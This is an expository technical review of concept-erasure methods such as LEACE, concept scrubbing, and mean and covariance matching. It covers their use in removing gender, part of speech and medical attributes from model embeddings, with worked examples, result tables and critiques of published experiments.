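Deleting the difference of means makes the means equal, but a smaller edit can usually do the same. Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest affine edit that equalises the means. An affine edit multiplies the vector by a matrix P and adds a constant.

The matrix Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the coordinates of X and the group labels, with one column for each group. An affine edit with linear part P changes this matrix to PΣ_XZ. Linear probes fail exactly when PΣ_XZ is zero, so P must send every column of Σ_XZ to zero. With two groups, the columns all lie along the difference of means. With k groups, they span at most k − 1 dimensions. This condition determines which directions P must remove but not where it sends other vectors, so P can be chosen to keep the edit small.

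LEACE has four steps:

1. Whiten the vectors. Subtract their mean and multiply by W, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the subspace that correlates with the concept. In whitened coordinates, the covariances with the labels are WΣ_XZ, and the columns of this matrix span the subspace. Any direction at right angles to it is uncorrelated with the concept.
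3. Project that subspace out, which means setting each vector's component within it to zero.
4. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

In one formula, with Q for the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which equals the ordinary inverse when W is invertible. CORAL also begins by whitening the vectors, but it then recolours them with another domain's covariance, whereas LEACE returns them to their original coordinates.

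Whitening makes the edit minimal. We can choose whitened axes so that the first few span the concept subspace. Each coordinate, before and after the edit, is a weighted sum of the components along these axes. Because the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change in a coordinate is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. The means are equal only if the weights on the concept axes are zero. LEACE sets those weights to zero and leaves the others alone, which is the smallest change that makes the means equal. This holds for each coordinate separately, so the same edit is smallest no matter how much importance we give to errors in different coordinates.

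### The four points again

In the earlier example, x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Only x₂ is correlated with the label, so c = (0, 1). Whitening maps a point (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁)/√5, which turns the four points into the corners of a square. The concept direction becomes (−1, 2)/√5, and each point's component along this direction equals the point's label. Removing the component leaves two distinct points, (2, 1)/√5 and its negative. Undoing the whitening sends them to (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

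| Original point | Group | After deleting the difference of means | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Deleting the difference-of-means direction removes x₂ entirely, giving an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses x₁ to reconstruct the part of x₂ unrelated to the concept, which reduces the average squared change to 1.

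With two groups the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − c · w·(x − E[X]) / (w·c), where w = Σ⁻¹c

LEACE uses the least-squares probe w to estimate how much of the concept a vector contains, then subtracts that amount along c. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and the simple deletion uses c for both.

LEACE changes the vectors less than simple deletion does, but this doesn't help a new linear probe trained on the edited vectors. Both methods discard the same direction, so an invertible linear map turns one set of edited vectors into the other. The smaller change does help components that can't adapt to the edit, such as the later layers of a network, which were trained on vectors like the originals.

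LEACE needs labels for the vectors used to fit it, but not for the vectors it edits. When those are labelled too, Belrose and colleagues give an even smaller edit, which shifts all the vectors in a group by the same amount so that the group's mean matches the common mean.

### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a dataset of short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. They took one vector per biography from the last layer of BERT and erased gender from it. LEACE removed only one dimension, but a logistic regression probe then did no better than chance at predicting gender. They also tried R-LACE and INLP, removing up to 100 dimensions. R-LACE came close to the same result with a small edit, but INLP did not.

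They also measured the effect on a classifier that predicts professions. The true-positive gap for nurses is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. Erasure reduced the root mean square of this gap over all professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

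Refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The overall means for men and women were still equal, but the gap compares them within a profession, where their means can still differ. The refitted classifier could apparently use some of the gender information that remained. He et al. study this kind of leakage in medical images.

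### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Erasure can also help show whether a network uses a concept. If erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) makes a language model much worse at predicting words, the model presumably relied on that information. But almost any deletion does some damage, so the result is weak evidence unless the edit is small. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still predict the tags better than guessing.

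Belrose and colleagues edited one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model filled in missing words. With LEACE, performance changed little up to layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but INLP removed so many dimensions that this effect is hard to attribute to part of speech.

After an edit to a single layer, later layers can rebuild the concept from any nonlinear traces that remain. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations at all later layers, so they worked through the layers in order, fitting LEACE to each layer's activations and editing them before passing the result to the next layer.

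They did this with seven language models, using about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the edits and another 4.2 million to test them. An automatic tagger supplied the parts of speech. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions at every layer. They also tried SAL, an older method that removes the concept directions without adjusting for correlations between coordinates, like the simple deletion in the example. The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common each one is, without using context.

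| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
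| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech with LEACE more than doubled the loss in every model, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

I think the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Three of the Pythia models did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies, so some of the rise in loss is probably general damage. The comparison with SAL also suggests this. Both methods equalise the means for part of speech, yet SAL's loss on LLaMA 7B is 1.51 bits higher than LEACE's. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.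 LEACE could have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the smallest edit in squared distance isn't necessarily the least harmful.

LEACE's edit is also the smallest only on average. In the four-point example, it moved (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is further from the origin. In early scrubbing runs, the activations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with SAL wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance. Any such mixture still equalises the means.

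The random control is also weak because it matches the number of deleted directions but not how much of the activations they account for. Part-of-speech directions may account for much more than random ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies LEACE and compares it with a stricter control that matches the energy of the deletion. In BERT's layer 11, erasing negation shrank the distances between minimally different inputs by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control. This suggests that the choice of directions can matter even when the amount deleted is the same, though the edits tested were simpler than scrubbing every layer.

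Even with a perfect control, the rise in loss would show only that the model depends on information correlated with part of speech, not how much it uses part of speech itself. LEACE removes everything that linearly predicts the tag, which may include other properties of the word, such as how common it is. It also leaves nonlinear traces of the tag that the model might use.

### Equal means don't limit accuracy

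The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy, and a linear rule can do far better than the 58% it reached on two groups with different spreads. Suppose one group is always at 0, while the other is at −1 with probability 0.9 and at +9 with probability 0.1. The second group's mean is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so the means agree. If the groups are equal in size, a rule that assigns everything below −0.5 to the second group is right 95% of the time, missing only the points at +9. If we make the outlier rarer and move it further out to keep the mean at 0, accuracy approaches 100%.

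Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident errors. A probe with score −(x + 0.5) for the second group has the same threshold and 95% accuracy, but it wrongly assigns the points at +9 to the first group with probability close to 1. This raises its average loss to 0.93, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess.

A probe can classify every example correctly even when its loss is close to that of a constant guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that a probe might assign the correct group a probability only slightly above one half in every case. If that probability is 51%, the loss is 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. This can't happen when the group means are exactly equal, but it can when a small difference remains.

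### New data

LEACE equalises the means of the sample used to fit it, so the true means almost always still differ. Suppose the groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, and we fit LEACE on n vectors from each, with d coordinates. Sampling error leaves the true means about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 vectors per group, the gap is 1.24 standard deviations, and the best linear rule identifies a new vector's group 73% of the time. With 100,000 vectors per group, that falls to 52.5%.

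Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, repeated the biography experiment with separate data for fitting LEACE, training the probe and testing it. Erasure reduced the linear probe's accuracy at identifying gender from 99.1% to 58.6%, while always guessing the larger group would score 53.5%. On versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the probe scored 68.5%. If they used the usual training set of about 256,000 biographies, the Gaussian calculation predicts less than one point of leakage, not the five points between 53.5% and 58.6%. The difference may arise because real activations have heavier tails, or because the training and test biographies differ in other ways.

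Leakage was much higher for speakers' identities in HuBERT, a speech model. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. A linear probe identified the new speakers 54.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% before erasure and a baseline of 2.7%. When they fitted LEACE on the probe's own training data, accuracy fell to the baseline. Sampling error is only part of the problem, because the features that distinguish one set of speakers may differ from those that distinguish another. Fitting on 1,172 speakers and removing 500 of the 768 dimensions reduced accuracy to 6.9%, but errors in recognising speech sounds rose from 12.2% to 17.1%.

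### Multiclass classifiers trained on guarded vectors

People who receive guarded vectors will often train a linear classifier on them for some other task. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that when this classifier has more than two classes, its predictions can still reveal a lot about the erased concept.

Suppose one group is split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both means are zero. A linear classifier with four classes has the scores x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The highest score identifies the quadrant, and therefore the group. Each score has the same average in both groups, but choosing the highest is not a linear operation, so a second linear classifier that receives only the predicted class can recover the group every time.

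Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a two-class classifier's predictions leak no more than the vectors do. Their proof assumes the vectors are guarded against probes that can output only two probability values, which LEACE doesn't guarantee. In the example with 95% accuracy, the threshold is itself a two-class classifier, and its predictions reveal the group 95% of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested this on BERT's vectors for the biographies, with R-LACE as the eraser. Linear probes scored no more than 2 points above the majority baseline on the guarded vectors. They then trained a multiclass classifier together with a second classifier that predicts gender from its output. Between four and eight classes were enough to recover gender almost completely. The classes were learned purely to reveal gender and were not professions. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished between two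 professions leaked much less information about gender.

The two classifiers together act as a nonlinear probe, so erasers built to resist such probes can do better on this dataset. With the method of Simai and colleagues, three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender with accuracy at most 3.1 points above the majority baseline, while profession accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%.

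## Reducing gender bias in profession prediction by matching means and covariances

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. They measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the direction from "she" to "he". For words such as "nurse", which aren't gendered by definition, they set that component to zero. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained embeddings that concentrated gender in a single coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this measure, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the methods mostly hid the bias.

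Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the debiased vectors into two groups without any labels. The split agreed with the original bias for 92.5% of the words after Bolukbasi's method and 85.6% after Zhao's, compared with 99.9% and 100% without debiasing.

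This is because most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were before debiasing. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of male-biased or female-biased words among its nearest neighbours. After Bolukbasi's method, this measure's correlation with the original bias fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias 88.9% of the time after Bolukbasi's method and 96.5% after Zhao's.

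These results come from the most stereotyped words, so they probably overstate how much gender information remains in the average word. They also aren't evidence that equal means are insufficient, because neither method equalised the means of the male-biased and female-biased words. Deleting a direction chosen by hand leaves any difference that lies along other directions. The GloVe experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues is better evidence against relying on linear erasure, because a nonlinear network still recovered gender after INLP had reduced linear probes to chance.

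### Repairing whole distributions

Feldman and colleagues had already gone beyond matching means in 2015, when they proposed repairing data by giving both groups the same distribution. For a single feature, the repair replaces each value with the average of the two groups' values at that rank, so everyone keeps their rank within their own group. Suppose test scores are normally distributed in both groups, with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 in the first and mean 70 and standard deviation 5 in the second. The repaired scores have mean 65 and standard deviation 7.5. A person one standard deviation above their group's mean moves to 72.5, from 70 in the first group or from 75 in the second.

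Repairing features one at a time can miss differences in how they combine. In the parity example, each coordinate already has the same distribution in both groups, so this repair would change nothing, and the product of the coordinates would still identify the group. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) extends the repair to many features by moving both groups to a joint distribution between them, called a Wasserstein barycentre. If the repair is exact, every classifier accepts the same share of each group.

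del Barrio and colleagues also proved how well a classifier can recover group membership from imperfectly repaired data. Take the average of its error rates in the two groups. The lowest value that any classifier can achieve is

½ (1 − total variation distance)

where the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one event. For the parity triples this distance is 1, so the lowest error is zero despite the equal means and covariances.

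Full repair is hard to compute for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, and Singh and colleagues note that most methods of this kind have results only on toy datasets. A repair fitted to a sample also defines new positions only for the points in that sample, though *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends it to other points by interpolation. Matching means and covariances avoids both difficulties because it gives a formula that applies to any vector.

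### Shifting one group to the other's mean

Singh and colleagues developed their two edits for steering, so the edits change one group's vectors and leave the other's unchanged. Let the vectors of men's biographies have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of women's biographies have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Each edit replaces the vector x of a man's biography with Ax + b.

The simpler edit has to make the means equal, so Aμ₁ + b = μ₂. With this constraint, the average squared distance that the men's vectors move is

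E‖x − Ax − b‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + E‖(I − A)(x − μ₁)‖²

The cross term is zero because x − μ₁ has mean zero. The first term on the right is the same for every permitted edit, and the second is zero when A is the identity matrix. The smallest edit is therefore a shift that adds μ₂ − μ₁ to every man's vector. Researchers were already steering language models with shifts like this, and the derivation gives a reason for the practice.

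The shift is closely related to the version of LEACE for labelled vectors, which moves both groups to their common mean. The two methods produce vectors that differ only by an offset that is the same for everyone. A linear classifier can cancel this offset by adjusting its constant term, so it can make the same predictions from either set of vectors.

### Matching the covariances as well

The second edit must also satisfy AΣ₁Aᵀ = Σ₂. Many matrices do this, including some bad ones. For example, if the two covariances are already equal, A = −I satisfies the equation. It reflects every man's vector through the mean, so male nurses land on the opposite side from female nurses. The means and covariances match, but a profession classifier trained on the result would treat male and female nurses very differently. Choosing the edit that moves the vectors least avoids this.

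All the solutions have the form

A = Σ₂^½ R Σ₁^−½

where R is any rotation or reflection. Read from right to left, the formula whitens the men's vectors, rotates or reflects them, and recolours them with the women's covariance. The average squared movement is now

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr(AΣ₁)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr Σ₁ is the total variance of the men's vectors. Only the last term depends on R. It contains the covariance of each coordinate's old value with its new value, added up over the coordinates, and the best edit makes this sum as large as possible. As *Convergence of the vertical Gradient flow for the Gaussian Monge problem* (2023) explains, the solution comes from polar decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection and a symmetric stretch. The result is

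A = Σ₁^−½ (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ Σ₁^−½

and the edit sends x to μ₂ + A(x − μ₁). With one coordinate, A is just the ratio of the two standard deviations.

The two constraints don't determine A by themselves, as the example with A = −I shows. An appendix by Singh and colleagues states that they do, and that minimising the movement is therefore unnecessary. This would be true if A also had to be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that it only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) gives the same formula as the unique symmetric positive definite solution.

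CORAL uses R = I, so it whitens and recolours without rotating in between. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) points out that the two maps coincide when the covariance matrices commute, meaning that the order in which we multiply them makes no difference. This happens when both distributions vary along the same principal axes, as in the head-and-hat example.

For a case where they differ, let the source have two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1. In the target, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. Ignoring the means and CORAL's added identity matrix, the maps are

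- CORAL: (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₁ + 2x₂)
- least movement: (x₁, x₂) → (1.07x₁ + 0.66x₂, 0.66x₁ + 1.81x₂)

CORAL and the other map both produce the target covariance exactly, but the average squared movement is 3 for CORAL and 2.83 for the other map. The gap is larger for long, thin clouds. For two clouds at 45 degrees to each other, each with variance 100 along its length and 1 across it, the figures are 81 and 56.

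When both groups are Gaussian, the least-movement map is also the optimal transport map. Any map that turns one group's distribution into the other's must match both the mean and the covariance, and no map that does so, linear or not, can make the last term in the movement formula larger than the least-movement map makes it.

*Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) gives a more general condition. The two groups' distributions can have any shape with finite variances, as long as an affine map with a symmetric positive-definite matrix turns one into the other. The same formula then gives that map, which is optimal. If men's and women's vectors differ in any other way, the edit still matches their means and covariances but leaves the distributions different.

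Estimating the map requires at least as many vectors from the moved group as there are coordinates, since otherwise Σ₁ has no inverse. According to Flamary and colleagues, the estimation error then falls roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. In *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, Singh (2025) handles scarce data by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, much as CORAL does.

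### Bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues turned Gonen and Goldberg's idea into a quantity that they could analyse. They compare the average squared distance between two people of the same gender with the average between a man and a woman, and call the difference the expected bias by neighbours. For independent draws, the averages are

- two men: 2 tr Σ₁
- a man and a woman: tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

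Once the means and covariances agree, the two are equal and the expected bias is zero, whatever the shape of the distributions. Equal means and equal total variances are enough for this, even if the full covariances differ. So if men's and women's vectors already had the same total variance, a simple shift to match the means would also remove the expected bias.

The average distance over all pairs is a poor guide to which points are nearest. In the parity example, the average squared distance is 6 both within and between groups, but two triples from the same group are identical a quarter of the time, while triples from different groups never are. In a large sample, every point's nearest neighbours would be exact copies of it, so 100% of them would come from its own group even though the expected bias by neighbours is zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still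 encode bias, so they measured those neighbourhoods directly.

### Predicting professions

Singh and colleagues tested the edits on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies covering 28 professions, which Belrose and colleagues also used for LEACE. They took one vector per biography from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama2-7b, reducing Llama's vectors to 768 coordinates. They moved men's vectors towards women's, and report that the choice of direction made little difference in preliminary experiments. They then trained a logistic regression to predict profession from the edited vectors.

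The gap in the table is again the root mean square of the true-positive gap across professions, so lower is better. The post-processing method from Xian and colleagues uses approximate optimal transport, and it did not converge for Llama.

| Edit | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama2-7b gap | Llama2-7b accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
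| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146 | 74.2% | 0.112 | 62.7% | – | – |
| Means | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching both means and covariances gave the smallest gap for every encoder and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. On BERT and Llama it reduced the gap by about 40%, while matching the means alone barely changed it. On GPT-2, most of the improvement came from matching the means. LEACE and the simple shift performed almost identically, as expected, since both equalise the means. The table does not include variation between runs, but the pattern is consistent across three quite different encoders.

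Covariances affect even a linear classifier, because a threshold can accept different fractions of two groups whose scores differ only in spread. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, a threshold of 2 accepts 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. Matching covariances removes this source of unequal treatment.

As with LEACE, equality over all men and all women doesn't guarantee equality within a profession, and the gap there can even grow. Suppose one feature is normally distributed around −1 for nurses and +1 for surgeons, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no difference between men and women in the same job. 80% of women are nurses and 80% of men are surgeons, and the rest have the other job. A threshold at 0 classifies 97.7% of both men and women correctly. The overall means are −0.6 for women and 0.6 for men, so mean matching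 shifts the men's values down by 1.2. Male surgeons are now around −0.2, close to the female nurses at −1. With equal numbers of men and women, the best new threshold is −0.6, which recognises 99.9% of female surgeons but only 79% of male ones, a gap of 21 points where there was none before. Matching covariances wouldn't help, because the variances already agree.

CORAL has the same problem when class proportions differ between domains. The share of women varies across professions in Bias in Bios, so some of this damage probably occurred, but the benefits were evidently larger.

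The neighbour test gave a similar ranking. Singh and colleagues took 1,000 random biographies and measured what share of each one's nearest neighbours had the same gender label. Matching both moments reduced this share more than matching only the means did. Among the 128 nearest neighbours, it fell to about 52%, which Singh and colleagues treat as the random baseline because 52% of the biographies are men's. But two random biographies from such a dataset have the same label 50.1% of the time, so slight clustering may remain. Biographies might also cluster by gender among their closest few neighbours without affecting this figure much, because a neighbourhood of 128 is fairly wide.

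### Tweets in two dialects

The second fairness experiment varied the relation between the hidden attribute and the task. Singh and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and inferred from emojis whether each tweet's sentiment was positive or negative. Each subset had equal numbers of tweets in the two dialects and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, but the share of African-American English tweets that were positive varied from 50% to 95%. They moved Standard American English vectors towards the African-American English ones and again trained a logistic regression, now to predict sentiment. The table gives four of the ten settings.

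| Positive share | Gap: no edit | Gap: means | Gap: both | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: means | Accuracy: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Here, matching only the means gave a smaller gap than also matching covariances in seven of the ten settings, and was at least as accurate in all ten. Perhaps the dialects differed mainly in their means, so estimating a full covariance map would only introduce error.

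The accuracy figures are less encouraging than the gaps. (They also differ from those in the paper's main text, which gives 75.9% before the edit and 75.1% after it in the 50% setting.) Some loss is unavoidable in the 95% setting, because dialect alone would predict sentiment correctly 95% of the time and the edit is meant to remove that cue. But in the 50% setting, where dialect doesn't help predict sentiment, the classifier reached 84.5%. If the edit had removed only dialect, accuracy in the 95% setting should have stayed near that level instead of falling to 64.7%. The edit probably removed information about sentiment too, as in the nurse and surgeon example. When most tweets in one dialect are positive and most in the other are negative, the difference between the dialects' means is largely a difference in sentiment, and the shift removes it.

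### What the fairness results leave open

The gap is evidence only about linear classifiers trained to predict profession. Singh and colleagues didn't train a new probe to recover gender from the edited biographies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit hid gender. A nonlinear profession classifier might also use differences that a logistic regression can't.

To choose which vectors to edit, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender from each vector, and applied the map only to biographies it classified as men's. The network was right 96.8% of the time, but its mistakes left some men's vectors unchanged and moved some women's vectors away from those of other women. LEACE needs no such predictor, but an employer who wanted the smaller gap would have to infer every applicant's gender, which could be legally or ethically awkward. Treating the groups differently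 can also leave new traces of the gender label in the edited vectors.

### Later tests

The results for matching both moments have had little independent testing. Singh's master's thesis contains the same tables as the original paper. Simai and colleagues ran a partial test in 2026, using the same biographies but a different kind of classifier. They trained a nonlinear network with five hidden layers to predict profession from the original vectors, then froze it. They then moved women's vectors towards men's and ran the network on the moved vectors.

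| Encoder | Gap: means | Gap: both | Accuracy: means | Accuracy: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.109 | 0.154 | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.115 | 0.178 | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| LLaMA | 0.100 | 0.141 | 82.3% | 77.1% |

Matching covariances as well as means left a larger gap than matching means alone, reversing the earlier ranking, and lowered accuracy by another four to six points. Simai and colleagues' method, a nonlinear autoencoder, did about as well as matching means alone, with slightly smaller gaps.

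This doesn't contradict the original result, because that classifier was trained after the edit and could adapt to the new vectors, while the frozen one was trained only on unedited vectors. The covariance map stretches and mixes the coordinates of one group, so it may move vectors into regions where the frozen network is unreliable, whereas a shift preserves the differences between vectors within the group. The frozen-classifier test also changed the classifier from linear to nonlinear and reversed the direction of the move, so it can't isolate the effect of freezing. There seems to be no published test that retrains a nonlinear profession classifier after covariance matching.

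Simai and colleagues tested whether gender could be recovered in a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B. They converted vectors from one gender to the other and trained new probes to identify the original gender. The probes were right 78.1% of the time on untouched vectors, 93.8% after the mean shift and 89.1% after matching both moments. Both edits made the original gender easier to recover, presumably because they apply different maps to men's and women's vectors. Both still worked for steering. After matching both moments, the model preferred words of the new gender in 90.2% of cases.

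To hide gender in biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, go back to matching whole distributions. They search for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups, using a Gaussian kernel. They describe this as a much stronger constraint than matching means and covariances. The projection is the same for everyone, so it needs no gender predictor once fitted, and it can't be undone because it discards dimensions. In practice, minimising the discrepancy doesn't make the means exactly equal, so one version of the method first removes the difference in means with an orthogonal form of LEACE, then searches for a projection of what remains.

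## Sharing medical-image embeddings when the task and the hidden attribute are related

Hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model together can share embeddings instead of X-rays. An embedding is the activation vector that a large pretrained network produces for an image. Embeddings take less space than images, and a partner can train a small classifier on them, but they contain much more information than the diagnosis. In a study by He and colleagues, a hospital shares chest X-ray embeddings so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past invasive treatment.

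LEACE would give patients with and without a tube the same mean embedding. But doctors insert chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the attribute to hide is strongly related to the diagnosis the hospital wants to share.

### What the diagnosis already reveals

He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A tube appears in 39% of the 3,196 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, but in only 1% of the rest. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a fair guess about the tube without an embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation, and no edit to the embeddings can prevent it while recipients can still work out the diagnosis.

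The measure of association, β, is the share of tube patients who have a collapsed lung minus the share of patients without a tube who have one. Here β is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Ranking patients by diagnosis alone detects the tube with an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886. If the embedding contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can do better.

He and colleagues measure what the embedding adds by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. Among these patients, the diagnosis can't help predict the hidden attribute, so an AUROC reliably above 0.5 must come from the embedding.

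Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that useful embeddings must reveal something about some attribute beyond what the task label reveals, if the input never makes the label completely certain. Suppose the embeddings raise accuracy on a balanced two-way label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Then, for some attribute, giving an attacker the embeddings as well as the label raises the attacker's accuracy by about the same factor or more. The theorem doesn't specify which attribute, so a hospital may still be able to hide a particular one, such as the tube.

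### Equal overall means, unequal means within each diagnosis

Suppose 100 patients have a tube and 100 don't. A collapsed lung affects 80 of the patients with a tube and 20 of those without. The embedding has two coordinates. The first averages 10 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, with or without a tube. The second averages 6 for patients with a tube and 0 for the others, whatever the diagnosis.

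Tube patients then average (8, 6) and the others (2, 0), so the means differ by 6 in each coordinate. LEACE discards the direction of this difference. All that remains is the first coordinate minus the second, with these averages:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 (80 patients) | −6 (20 patients) |
| Collapsed lung | 10 (20 patients) | 4 (80 patients) |
| Everyone | 2 | 2 |

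Patients with and without the tube have the same overall mean, so no linear probe for the tube beats a constant guess under a convex loss. But within each diagnosis, patients with the tube average 6 lower than those without it.

If the values in each of the four groups are normally distributed with standard deviation 3, an attacker who knows only the diagnosis is right about the tube 80% of the time. An attacker who sees only the edited value can be right at most about 69% of the time, whether the attack is linear or nonlinear. An attacker with both the diagnosis and the edited value can be right at most 89% of the time, and a linear probe achieves this.

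The example also shows why a common audit fails. The auditor attacks the edited vectors and concludes that they leak nothing extra if the attack is less accurate than guessing from the task label alone. The vectors in the example would pass, since the attack's 69% is below the label's 80%. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) rely on this comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their nonlinear attacker guessed a person's sex from vectors meant for detecting smiles with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% from the smile label alone. They conclude that the vectors reveal no more than the task prediction does. Their method may well have worked, but this comparison can't establish that.

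### The incompatibility result

He and colleagues prove that LEACE isn't to blame for the leakage in the table. Take any linear score computed from the edited vectors, and suppose that within each diagnosis its mean is the same with and without a tube. Call this mean g₁ for collapsed lungs and g₀ otherwise. The overall means are then

- tube: 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀
- no tube: 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀

and they differ by 0.6(g₁ − g₀), or in general by β(g₁ − g₀). If the overall means are also equal, this must be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ equals g₀, and the score has the same mean for sick and healthy lungs. So when task and attribute are associated, an edit can't equalise the overall means and the means within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the diagnosis.

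Nonlinear erasure requires the same choice. If the edited vectors are completely independent of the tube but still contain information about the diagnosis, they must leak information about the tube within at least one diagnosis group.

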